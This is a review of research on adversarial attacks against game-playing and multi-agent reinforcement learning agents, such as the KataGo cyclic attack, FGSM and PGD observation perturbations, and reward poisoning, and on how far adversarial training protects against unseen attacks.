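In the cyclic attack, the adversary typically starts with a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo could still save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, as any amateur would, but it plays elsewhere because its network rates the ring as safe. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses just one move before the adversary captures the ring, which costs KataGo so many stones that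 it loses the game.

The cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, about a hundred times as many as the passing adversary, though part of that training was to make it work against KataGo with search. The adversary plays Go so badly that it loses to amateurs, but it won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games with 10 million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

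Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player of the adversary's strength should never beat either program.

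### Practice from lost positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as Wu added other arrangements of the ring that Go players online had found. Tseng and colleagues call this positional adversarial training. KataGo plays both sides in these games, so it trains on the positions that the attacker creates without playing against the attacker.

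Adversarial training protected KataGo well against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the defended networks. After that, it won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still used a ring, in a slightly different way.

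Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on the December 2023 network, which had received more than three times as much of this practice. A further 1,098 GPU-days of training produced a cyclic adversary that won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Unlike the original adversary, it built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. They suspect that the defence left fewer variants that work, so the adversary had to specialise.

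They also trained an adversary from an early checkpoint, saved before the original one had discovered the ring, and it found a new attack, called the gift attack. Go's superko rule forbids a player to recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary arranges the stones so that KataGo plays a pointless move that offers two stones, which the adversary captures. KataGo then needs to recapture one stone, but superko forbids it, and a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead comes back to life. KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. A human player would avoid the trap by not offering the stones.

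The gift adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits after 1,865 GPU-days of training, about 6% of what KataGo's own training used. Its win rate fell off sharply above about 1,000 visits, so more search corrects this weakness much more easily than it corrects the ring. The defence does not seem to have created the weakness, since Wu found that older networks also misjudge the positions. The adversary won no games against the undefended KataGo of 2022, probably because its play was tuned to one particular network.

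Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the retrained cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary's had fallen from 91% to 0% (none of 200 games) at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then further trained the 2023 cyclic adversary against the May 2024 network. After only 293 GPU-days, it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The ring of stones in its attack was larger and more oblong than before. The team stopped training while the win rate was still rising because games with that much search had come to require a lot of compute.

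This last adversary also beat the older network of December 2023, and at 65,536 visits it won more often (35%) than the adversary trained against that network. The December network was therefore already vulnerable to the large ring, but the earlier adversary had not found it. Pelrine found the large ring easier to copy by hand than the other variant. He beat the December network with it on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits, while the other variant had taken him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits.

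### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's defence relied on people to notice each attack and write down positions, and it used very few of these positions because KataGo has to stay good at ordinary Go. Tseng and colleagues tried automating the process and giving priority to robustness. Their method, iterated adversarial training, started from the undefended KataGo of June 2022 and the original cyclic adversary. Like robust adversarial reinforcement learning, it alternates between training the two sides, but it uses long phases and includes many games without an adversary. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate against the adversary levelled off. The adversary then trained until it won most games at a chosen search setting or the round's compute budget ran out.

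The 18% figure came from preliminary experiments. Games against the adversary supply only KataGo's own moves as training data, while self-play games supply both sides' moves, so 18% of the games provided about 10% of the data. With 20% or more, KataGo often became much weaker at ordinary Go, and with 5% or less it learned the defence slowly.

After nine rounds of adversarial training, KataGo still beat every adversary it had trained against, probably because the training data kept games from all previous rounds. In each round it soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits, but it rarely reached 100%, even against opponents that play terrible Go. At very low search settings it remained easy to beat throughout. The defence also made it weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits the final network lost 66% of its games to the undefended network it started from, though it was still clearly superhuman.

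Tseng and colleagues then tested the defence against attackers that had not been used to train it. In the ninth and last round, they trained the adversary for longer than in most earlier rounds and did not train a defence against it. This adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It too used a ring, now with a small diamond of stones inside.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary from the early checkpoint, without access to the intermediate defenders. They named it after "atari", the Go term for a group that the opponent can capture on the next move. The adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari while a long, complicated ring forms around them. At the decisive moment, KataGo could save itself by capturing any of several stones. Instead it defends a connection between two parts of the ring, which fills its own last empty point. This adversary won 81%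 of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. Another adversary, which oddly passes on its first few turns, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

Some of the intermediate rounds show how this kind of test can make a defence look stronger than it is. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their target defenders, except at very low search. If the project had ended after round eight, it would have looked as if KataGo had become hard to attack. But the ninth adversary beat all the earlier defenders, including those three, even with extensive search. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker adversaries kept refining the first partly successful strategy they found. The same doubt applies to the fresh adversary's 4%. Its progress had stalled when training stopped, but the original cyclic adversary had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly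 improved.

### Did the defences make attacks harder?

The table collects the main results from Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues. The percentages are the attackers' win rates at three search settings for KataGo. The training figures include the earlier adversaries that each attacker started from. A dash marks a setting with no figure in either paper's main results.

| Defender | Attacker | Attacker's training (GPU-days) | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
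| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 2,223 | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 3,378 | – | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 1,865 | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,476 | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 3,671 | – | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | 7,337 | – | 59% | 42% |
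| KataGo after nine rounds | Fresh "atari" | 1,401 | 81% | 4% | – |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Passing at the start | 2,434 | 91% | 5% | – |

On the pessimistic reading, the defences failed because KataGo trained on many cyclic positions without learning the general lesson. A novice can learn from a short explanation that a player whose stones form a ring should watch the ring's empty points and capture the stones inside. Most of the new attacks were only variants of the old one, and more training didn't obviously help. From May 2023 to May 2024, the share of games that a retrained attacker could win at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 65% to 75%. The attackers had different amounts of training and the later networks had a different design, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they give no sign that KataGo was getting close to safe.

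There is also evidence that training against a known opponent gives some protection against the next one. No later attack matched the 97% win rate that the original achieved at 4,096 visits. The undefended network lost 72% of games even at 10 million visits, while no attack on the defended KataGo networks won more than 56% at 65,536 visits. Wang and colleagues found that retraining their adversary took more compute for each point of win rate than attacking the undefended network had. Training a new adversary without building on the earlier ones was harder still, and the resulting adversary never worked well against a KataGo that searches deeply.

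However, at 256 visits, the fresh adversary was winning more than 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days, fewer than the original adversary needed to learn to exploit the undefended KataGo. The nine rounds of training made KataGo more robust only when it also searched a lot. A Go player can search more by using more time or hardware, but a robot that has to react within milliseconds may not have that option.

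In the 4,096-visit column, the same defender's transfer ratio varies widely with the new adversary it faces. Suppose that KataGo after nine rounds loses about 2% of games to the original adversary, a gain of 95 points. Against the ninth-round adversary, it gained 38 points over the undefended network, for a ratio of 0.4. Against the fresh adversary, it gained 93 points, for a ratio close to 1. An attacker can use whichever method works best, so 0.4 is the more relevant figure, and a better attack could lower it further. However, the ninth-round adversary had more than three times as much training as the original one, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the defence.

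The evidence of transfer is clearer when the attack is unseen but not adaptive. Tseng and colleagues took the cyclic adversary trained against the December 2023 network and played it, unchanged, against the defenders from the nine rounds, none of which had trained against it. The defenders got steadily better at beating it through the first four rounds and then stopped improving. By the end it won only 5% of games. Training against some cyclic attacks therefore helped against another, as long as that attack was not tuned to the new defender. Protection was weaker in the opposite direction. The ninth-round adversary won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which it had never played before.

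Adversarial training is effective and takes few resources when attackers copy published attacks. The Go results give far less reason to rely on it when attackers can run the defended system themselves and train against it, as anyone can with open-source software.

None of these attackers had white-box access, so their win rates don't show what an attacker with the network's parameters could achieve. Such an attacker is in principle at least as dangerous. Tseng and colleagues point out that it could copy the defender and win half its games without any training, so their method of measuring robustness by how much training an attack needs is of little use in that setting. But the parameters are not always a useful starting point. When they started an adversary from KataGo's own network instead of a weak one, its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point other runs had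 shown clear progress. A strong Go player may have to unlearn a good deal before it can play the absurd moves that the cyclic attack requires.

### Why the protection stayed narrow

Tseng and colleagues point to two shortcomings. The network generalises poorly from the attacks it has seen, and its training contained too few kinds of attack. The poor generalisation shows in KataGo's games against the nine iterated adversaries. All nine used rings, but with small changes to the ring's size, its position and the stones inside it, and KataGo lost many games to each new one until it had trained against that variation.

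Wang and colleagues looked inside the network for an explanation. They compared its activity on a cyclic position before and after swapping a single stone to break the ring, and a few channels in one layer reacted very differently. They found a similar difference in the same channels between the undefended network and an adversarially trained one. Training on poisoned games thus appears to act on the right part of the network, at least for the position they examined, which makes it more puzzling that attacks using slightly different rings still succeed.

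The number of attacks a program can be trained against is limited mainly by the computation needed to find them. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo to defend took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues conclude that training a Go program on a large enough collection of attacks may protect it fully. But at the average of about 570 GPU-days per attack, finding one hundred would take about 57,000 GPU-days, more than all of KataGo's training up to May 2024, and nobody knows whether a hundred would be enough. The researchers therefore recommend looking for faster ways to generate attacks, and mention latent adversarial training, which perturbs a network's internal activity instead of searching for a complete attacking strategy. They also suggest training with populations of opponents, and defences that keep adapting while an attacker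 is still learning.

The 18-to-1 ratio reflects how little effort it takes to repair a known attack, but a defender who wants to repair attacks before anyone uses them must also put in the effort to find them. The defender has to find every attack that matters, while an attacker needs to find only one.

Another possible cause was the type of network. KataGo and the other programs that lost to the cyclic attack all used, or probably used, convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring patches of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant points of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one for Go using only its own self-play games. It reached professional strength and won two of three games against professional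 players.

The transformer had the same weakness. The original cyclic adversary, which had never encountered a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After a further 409 GPU-days of training, the adversary won the 78% of games mentioned earlier, at 65,536 visits. The retrained adversary also beat a small convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues had trained for comparison, so it was not exploiting anything specific to transformers. The vulnerability appeared early in the transformer's training and showed no sign of going away as the program got stronger.

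With the type of network largely ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that only plays itself can settle on a rule for judging groups that works in all the games it actually plays. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by training an equally strong program another way. One detail from the transformer experiment fits, however, because it suggests that two different kinds of network acquired the same blind spot from self-play. The transformer lost one of its games against a professional in a notoriously difficult opening that early versions of KataGo had also misplayed. Wu had fixed this in KataGo by adding positions from the opening to its training, but the transformer had trained without them.

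A reader of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the Go experiments on the Alignment Forum, suggested another explanation: the attacks push the disaster so many moves into the future that the network doesn't detect it, and the search then spends too little effort on the moves that matter. More search lowers the attackers' win rates, which is consistent with this, and a ring can be doomed long before the adversary captures it. The gift attack fits less well, because there the loss follows within a small, fixed number of moves. A long horizon also doesn't easily explain one of the positions that Tseng and colleagues built by hand on an 11 by 11 board. Black was winning, but the transformer at 512 visits gave White a 79.9% chance. When they swapped one stone and broke the ring, its estimate for White correctly fell to 1.7%. The network seems to misjudge rings in particular. Both explanations may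 be partly right, since an evaluation error does the most damage where the search can't reach far enough to correct it.

### Go programs since 2024

These results describe networks from 2022 to 2024. KataGo began releasing a larger and stronger network in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because their software would have needed more engineering work. They mention a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which a hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers withstood a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but not completely. The study used fixed positions rather than an adaptive attack.

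KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement by a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the new design plays significantly stronger and makes fewer misreadings in complicated fights. It contains no results against adversarial policies. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a test in which a new adversary trained against one of these networks. The older transformer's 78% loss rate is a reason to doubt that the new design is enough to solve the problem. But that program had only 16 layers and less than 2% of the training that went into KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues left open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

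## Does training against one kind of perturbation protect against another kind?

Each new attack on KataGo took hundreds or thousands of GPU-days to train, so researchers could test only a handful. An attack on observations can require as little as one extra gradient calculation per move. Researchers can therefore train several defenders, each on a different attack, and test every defender against all the attacks.

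### Ways to falsify an observation

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from work on image classifiers, computes the perturbation $\delta$ of an observation $o$ in one step. Let $u$ be the move that the agent currently prefers, and let the loss $L(o, u)$ be higher the less likely the network is to choose $u$. For each input number, the gradient of $L$ shows whether raising or lowering that number would increase the loss. The attacker shifts every number in the harmful direction by the same amount:

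$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{o}\, L(o, u)\big).$$

The budget $\epsilon$ is the most that any single input value may change, so its meaning depends on the scale of the inputs. If a map cell is 1 for a wall and 0 for open floor, $\epsilon = 0.2$ lets the attacker lower a wall cell to 0.8 or raise a floor cell to 0.2, but the attacker can't remove the wall.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps of size $\alpha$, usually from a random starting point. It recalculates the gradient each time and cuts back any change that exceeds the budget:

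$$\delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\big(\delta_k + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{o}\, L(o + \delta_k, u))\big).$$

Random noise can be generated without a gradient or any knowledge of the defender. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every number in the observation, salt-and-pepper noise sets randomly chosen numbers to their minimum or maximum, and dropout blanks a whole channel, such as the one that shows obstacles.

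FGSM and PGD make the agent abandon its preferred move, but the replacement isn't necessarily a bad move, and these methods don't account for what happens later in the episode. A learned attacker is a second policy that chooses perturbations and whose reward is the negative of the team's. It can plan ahead, but it needs many episodes of training.

### StarCraft teams in 2023

*Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, July 2023) includes a cross-attack table for cooperative teams. The teams learned with QMIX, in which each agent has a network that scores its possible moves from its own observations. During training, a second network mixes the scores of the chosen moves into an estimate of the team's reward. This mixing network never lowers the estimate when one agent's score rises, so after training each agent can pick its own highest-scoring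 move, and together these moves have the highest team estimate.

The teams controlled two to five soldiers in each of four small StarCraft II battles. The attacks falsified every agent's observations at every step, with a budget of 0.2 in three battles and 0.05 in the fourth. One group of teams trained against FGSM, and another trained against FGSM with a penalty whenever a perturbation could change an agent's preferred move. The other two groups trained against learned attackers. In ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), the attacker outputs a change to every number that every agent observes. In PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), the attacker only picks a target move for each agent, and an FGSM step computes the perturbation that pushes the agent towards that move.

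The table gives the teams' win rates, averaged over the four battles.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | ATLA | PA-AD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary QMIX | 99.5% | 1.3% | 61.3% | 0.5% |
| FGSM | 94.8% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 85.0% |
| FGSM with penalty | 83.0% | 96.5% | 97.5% | 84.0% |
| ATLA | 85.8% | 0.8% | 75.5% | 3.8% |
| PA-AD | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 95.5% |

Training against FGSM protected well against PA-AD, with a transfer ratio of about 0.86, and training against PA-AD protected completely against FGSM. Training against ATLA protected against neither. With two marines against one zealot, it raised the win rate against ATLA from 0% to 100% but left it at 0% against FGSM and PA-AD. With three marines a side, it didn't protect even against ATLA, under which the ATLA-trained team won 2% of games and the ordinary team won 81%. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the number of values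 the ATLA attacker has to output, and they report that the attacker's training was unstable.

PA-AD training did not lower the win rate in clean episodes. FGSM training lowered it by 13 percentage points in one battle, 6 in another and not at all in the other two. The averages do not show that some teams did better under attack than in clean games. With three marines a side, the team trained with the penalty won only 34% of clean games, but 97% under FGSM and 82% under PA-AD. The ATLA-trained pair of marines likewise won 53% of clean games and every game under ATLA. These teams seem to have become dependent on falsified observations, much as Gleave and colleagues' runner lost the ability to play against an ordinary blocker when it trained only against the adversary. The robust training attacked all agents at every step and apparently included no clean episodes.

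This study is old and small. Robust training lasted 405,000 steps, whereas a 2026 study on the same StarCraft benchmark used 10 million, so ATLA may have failed partly for lack of training. Each figure for a battle comes from one trained team, tested only at the budget used in its training. Guo and colleagues also don't say whether they retrained the learned attackers for each defender. If they didn't, the results in the ATLA and PA-AD columns may measure resistance to attacks tuned to a different team. They didn't test PGD or random noise.

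### Path-finding in 2026

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, May 2026) covers both. Ahmed trained four agents to reach their own goals on an 8 by 8 grid within 64 steps. Each agent sees a 5 by 5 window around itself, with obstacles, other agents and a hint about the direction of its goal. All four use the same network, so a perturbation that misleads one will often mislead the others. One wrong turn can also block a corridor. The success rate is the share of agents that reach their goals.

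During training, Ahmed perturbed about 30% of the observations with FGSM or PGD at a budget of 0.15, using gradients from a frozen copy of the ordinary policy. In early experiments, the attack was updated as the defender learned, and the defender stopped exploring within a few iterations. Two penalties discouraged the policy from changing its choices when a clean observation was slightly perturbed, one for the worst perturbation PGD could find and the other for uniform random noise. Ahmed then kept the version of the policy that did best under FGSM and PGD on separate episodes, and optionally applied a smoothing step.

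The tests covered five families of attack in 21 settings. Training included FGSM and PGD attacks but not Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise or dropout attacks. At test time, the FGSM and PGD gradients came from the defender itself. Gaussian noise only loosely counts as an unseen attack, because one penalty used similar noise and the smoothing step used Gaussian noise.

| Policy | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.20 | PGD, ε = 0.30 | Mean of 21 settings | Worst setting |
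| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 72.5% | 42.5% | 73.3% | 2.5% |
| Adversarial training | 96.7% | 79.2% | 68.3% | 92.4% | 59.2% |
| The same, with smoothing | 95.0% | 82.5% | 75.8% | 94.8% | 77.5% |

The PGD columns show the lowest success rate from five random starts. Adversarial training still raised this rate by 26 points at $\epsilon = 0.30$, so it helped against attacks with twice the budget used in training.

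The 2.5% is harder to interpret. Ahmed attributes it to a single FGSM step at $\epsilon = 0.20$, yet the same policy scored 72.5% under PGD at the same budget. PGD is normally the stronger attack, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. Such a gap is possible in principle because both attacks try to change an agent's next move, and the perturbation that does this most effectively need not be the one that jams the whole team. The most striking improvement, from 2.5% to 59.2%, may therefore depend on a peculiarity of one attack setting.

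It is also unclear how much protection carried over to noise. Ahmed says that policies that survive gradient attacks tend to survive unstructured sensor errors too, but plots results for only one of the three noise families, Gaussian noise. The averages imply that the smoothed policy's average success across the seven salt-and-pepper and dropout settings was at least about 84%, even if all its failures occurred there. That is a good result, but without the ordinary policy's success in the same settings, nobody can tell how much of it came from the training, because the noise may have done little harm to begin with.

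### What the smoothing step added

The smoothing step adapts MACER (maximum certified radius), a method for image classifiers. It takes an observation, makes several copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and counts how often the policy still picks its usual move. If that share is $p_A$ and the runner-up's share is $p_B$, the margin is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

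where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Training penalises the policy when $R$ falls below a target. Ahmed used $\sigma = 0.10$ and a target of 0.20, which a policy reaches when it sticks to its usual move in about 98% of the noisy copies and one other move takes the rest.

If a policy decides by majority vote over noisy copies, the vote is guaranteed not to change under any perturbation with a total (Euclidean) length below $R$. But voting cut clean success to about 65%, so Ahmed recommends deploying the policy without voting, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

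Fine-tuning with the smoothing penalty raised the worst-case success from 59.2% to 77.5%, with a standard deviation of 6 points over three runs that all started from the same adversarially trained policy. The mean over all 21 settings rose by only 2.4 points (95% interval 0.4 to 4.9). Wider margins probably did not cause this, because the average $R$ hardly moved, from 0.139 to 0.141. The fine-tuning also raised the share of perturbed observations to 40% and encouraged more exploration. No policy in the comparison received these changes without the smoothing penalty, so their effects cannot be separated from the penalty's.

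A policy can have a larger margin and still perform much worse. Ahmed also applied the penalty to a student network trained on the finished policy's recorded episodes. The student had the largest margin of all, 0.207, but its clean success was 57.5% and its worst-case success 0.8%, because it reached situations that the recordings didn't cover.

### Differences in kind and in strength

FGSM, PGD and the two learned attackers all pick $\delta$ from the same set, in which no number changes by more than $\epsilon$. A policy that withstood the worst perturbation in that set would withstand all four attacks, so they arguably differ only in how well they search it. Guo and colleagues' results mostly fit this view. PA-AD and FGSM did far more damage to the ordinary teams than ATLA did, and training on either of them protected against ATLA, but training on ATLA did not protect against them. Protection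 also transferred easily between PA-AD and FGSM, but this is little evidence of what would happen with dissimilar attacks, since PA-AD contains an FGSM step.

The battle with two marines is an exception to this pattern. The ordinary team lost every game there under all three attacks, so ATLA was no weaker than the others by that measure, but training against it still gave no protection against them. The learned attacker had probably settled on a narrow range of perturbations, and the team adapted to those. Training against two attacks can give different protection even when the attacks have the same budget and do the same damage.

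Salt-and-pepper noise and dropout aren't in the set. They change some of the numbers completely, whereas a budget of 0.15 allows a slight change to all of them. A policy that has learned to ignore slightly faded walls may not have learned what to do when the walls vanish. These attacks therefore test transfer to a different kind of attack, but Ahmed gives no separate results for them.

### Poisoned rewards

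Work on a single agent gives a cleaner comparison. An in-context learner is a transformer that chooses each action from the record of its earlier actions and rewards in the current task, without changing its parameters. Unlike most policies, it still uses rewards after training, so an attacker can mislead it after deployment by falsifying them. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, first released in 2025, trained such a learner on 200 tasks at once, each with its own attacker that learned at the same time as the agent.

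In the main task, the learner chooses 500 times among five options with unknown average payouts, and the attacker falsifies about 40% of the rewards the learner sees. The measure is regret, the total payout lost by not always choosing the best option. Attackers trained against another run of the defended learner left it with a regret of 24.2, compared with 63.6 for the undefended learner. Attackers trained against five other algorithms left it with a similar regret, from 23.8 to 29.8, and their transfer ratios ranged from 0.78 to 0.89. In episodes without an attack, the defence raised regret slightly, from 11.5 to 13.0.

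The defence gave no benefit against random falsification, in which the attack added a fixed random offset to each option's reward, within the same budget. The undefended learner had a regret of 37.2 and the defended one 38.7. The random attack hurt the undefended learner much less than the learned attacks did, but it hurt the defended learner more, so a difference in strength can't explain the result. The learned attackers probably all distorted the rewards in a similar way, for instance by making good options look bad, so the defended learner could recognise and undo the distortion. It couldn't do this with random offsets because they have no such pattern.

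Sasnauskas and colleagues also built attackers that read the history of the episode and adjust their falsifications to it, which they call adaptive, though not in the usual sense. Under this attack, a learner trained only against simpler attackers had a regret of 88.1, compared with 97.9 for an undefended learner, but with intervals of about ±20, the difference could be chance. Training against the history-reading attackers reduced regret to 37.1. It also gave some protection against the simpler attackers, with a regret of 38.0 compared with 61.6 undefended, though a learner trained against those attackers reached 22.8. When there was no attacker, however, training against the history-reading attackers raised regret from 12.1 to 21.3.

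We would expect this asymmetry from the minimax objective, because an attacker that can read the history can also ignore it, and so can carry out every attack available to an attacker that can't read it.

### From one entry point to another

In the tests described so far, the attack enters at the same point in training and testing. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested transfer between attacks on observations and attacks on teammates' actions, in both directions. They trained QMIX teams for 10 million steps in six StarCraft II battles. Some teams trained against false observations, generated by FGSM or a learned attacker, and others against attackers that replace some agents' moves with harmful ones. Every team then faced both types of attack.

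Lee and colleagues also designed an attack that perturbs both observations and actions. In each episode, it randomly splits the team into two groups, hides each group from the other by setting the relevant observations to zero, and sometimes replaces one group's actions with those least related to what the other group is doing. Teams trained with FGSM or an action attack often did well against the attack they were trained on, but their win rates dropped sharply under the combined attack. Teams trained against the combined attack also performed well against the older observation and action attacks.

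In the same study, Lee and colleagues tested directly whether the kind of perturbation matters by varying how their attack falsified numbers while keeping its choice of which numbers to falsify. They then removed one soldier at random, an attack not used in training. With eight marines, the team trained with zeros won 88% of games, the team trained with Gaussian noise won 78%, and the team trained with FGSM won 39%. In another battle the figures were 89%, 72% and 78%, though the results for noise varied very widely. Zeros probably worked best because a teammate whose numbers are set to zero looks much like a missing one. In the eight-marine battle, leaving either the observation half or the action half out of the training attack also lowered the win rate substantially, so neither half could replace the other.

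Defences against different kinds of perturbation might conflict. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) altered the motor commands of a single simulated robot. The policies that resisted best often gave the largest or smallest command possible. Earlier work had found that policies resist false observations better when they respond smoothly to what they observe, which a policy that jumps between extremes is unlikely to do. Adversarial training roughly halved the attacker's success and somewhat worsened performance in episodes without attacks, but the researchers tested it only against attacks on motor commands.

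As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of whether training against false observations protects a team against falsified messages, or the reverse. Teams that receive messages as part of their observations are a partial exception. There also seems to be no published test of whether training against either falsified messages or altered teammates' actions protects against the other. No published test appears to pair an adversarial policy with another entry point. For example, the runner and KataGo faced only new opponents. Nobody seems to have tested whether training with poisoned rewards helps against any other attack.

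## Does training against many different adversaries widen the protection?

A defender that trains against one attacker may learn to counter that attacker's strategy and few others. Training against several attackers helps only if they behave differently, and attackers that share a goal can easily converge on the same strategy.

### Wind from either side

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary pushes it with a crosswind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push north at every step, so it may fall over when the wind stops. An adversary that varies its force at random from moment to moment is hardly better, because the gusts cancel out and the robot learns to expect no wind on average. The robot needs to learn that a strong, steady wind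 could come from either side, which a single adversary with the usual kind of policy can't teach it.

Vinitsky and colleagues' method, RAP (robustness via adversary populations), starts several adversaries from different random parameters and picks one at random for each episode. The adversary adds a limited disturbance to the robot's motor commands, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. Once the robot copes with one kind of disturbance, an adversary can do more damage with another, so the adversaries should become more varied. The objective doesn't reward variety directly, so the method relies on the random starting parameters and noise in the learning process to produce it. Vinitsky and colleagues expected all the adversaries to become identical if the robot had only one weakness. A larger population also leaves each adversary with fewer episodes to learn from.

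In tests on three simulated robots, new adversaries could exploit robots trained against a single adversary, while robots trained with RAP withstood them. RAP also helped when the researchers changed the robots' mass and friction, which the adversaries could not control. These robots acted alone, however, so the results don't show whether training against a population of adversaries helps a team with an adversarial member.

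### A growing list of message attacks

Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, applied the idea to teams that exchange messages. Their defence is a filter in which one network flags suspicious messages and another replaces each with an estimate of the original. In a game where three predators have to cooperate to catch prey, malicious messages cut the team's return by 33% to 40%, and the filter recovered most of the loss. When the researchers then froze the filter and retrained the attacker, the return fell again, by about 30% in one version of the game and 20% in the other.

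They responded with policy-space response oracles, a procedure from the 2017 paper by Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues. The trainer keeps a list of attackers and a list of filters, plays every attacker against every filter, and works out the best random mixture on each side. It then trains a new attacker against the mixture of filters and a new filter against the mixture of attackers, adds both to the lists, and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who starts with rock would add paper and then scissors, and end up mixing all three equally instead of cycling through them.

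Across six tasks with one malicious agent, this improved the team's expected return by only about 2% to 11% over a filter trained in the ordinary way. The main results don't show which attackers the two filters faced. They also don't include a test against an attacker retrained against the finished mixture, even though a retrained attacker had defeated the single filter.

### An archive of varied attackers

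*Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) made variety among attackers an explicit part of training. Its method, ROMANCE, trains StarCraft II teams against attackers with an attack budget, a limit of between four and eight replaced moves, depending on the battle. The attacker chooses when to attack and which soldier to target, but the replacement move is always the one that the soldier's own network rates lowest.

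An attacker with a small budget tends to spend it in the opening moments. To discourage this, Yuan and colleagues penalise it for departing from a reference policy that rarely attacks. They also reward the attackers for differing from one another. Let $v_j(\cdot \mid s)$ be the probabilities with which attacker $j$ picks each soldier, or nobody, in situation $s$, and let $\bar v$ be the average over all $n$ attackers. The diversity measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

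$$D(s) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(v_j(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\bar v(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If two attackers always hit the same soldier, $D$ is 0. If they always hit different soldiers, it is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The trainer averages $D$ over the situations in which at least one attacker strikes.

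An evolutionary loop decides which attackers to keep:

1. Pick several attackers from an archive, favouring those that do the most damage to the current team.
2. Train them against the frozen team to do more damage and to differ more from each other.
3. Compare each new attacker with the most similar one in the archive. If they differ by more than a threshold, add the new one, and otherwise keep one of the two at random. When the archive is full, delete the oldest attacker.
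4. Freeze the attackers, train the team against them, and return to step 1.

The archive is there to stop the team from forgetting attacks that it met early in training.

The table gives the resulting teams' win rates, averaged over six battles. The attackers in the last column came from extra runs of ROMANCE, so no team had trained against them.

| Training | No attack | Random attacks | New ROMANCE attackers |
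| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary QMIX | 95% | 75% | 32% |
| Random attacks | 96% | 76% | 53% |
| One learned attacker (RARL) | 87% | 69% | 58% |
| Population without a diversity term (RAP) | 94% | 80% | 70% |
| ROMANCE | 96% | 83% | 83% |

Training against a population of attackers worked better than training against a single one, and a deliberately varied population worked better still. Teams trained against one learned attacker did slightly worse than ordinary teams against random attacks.

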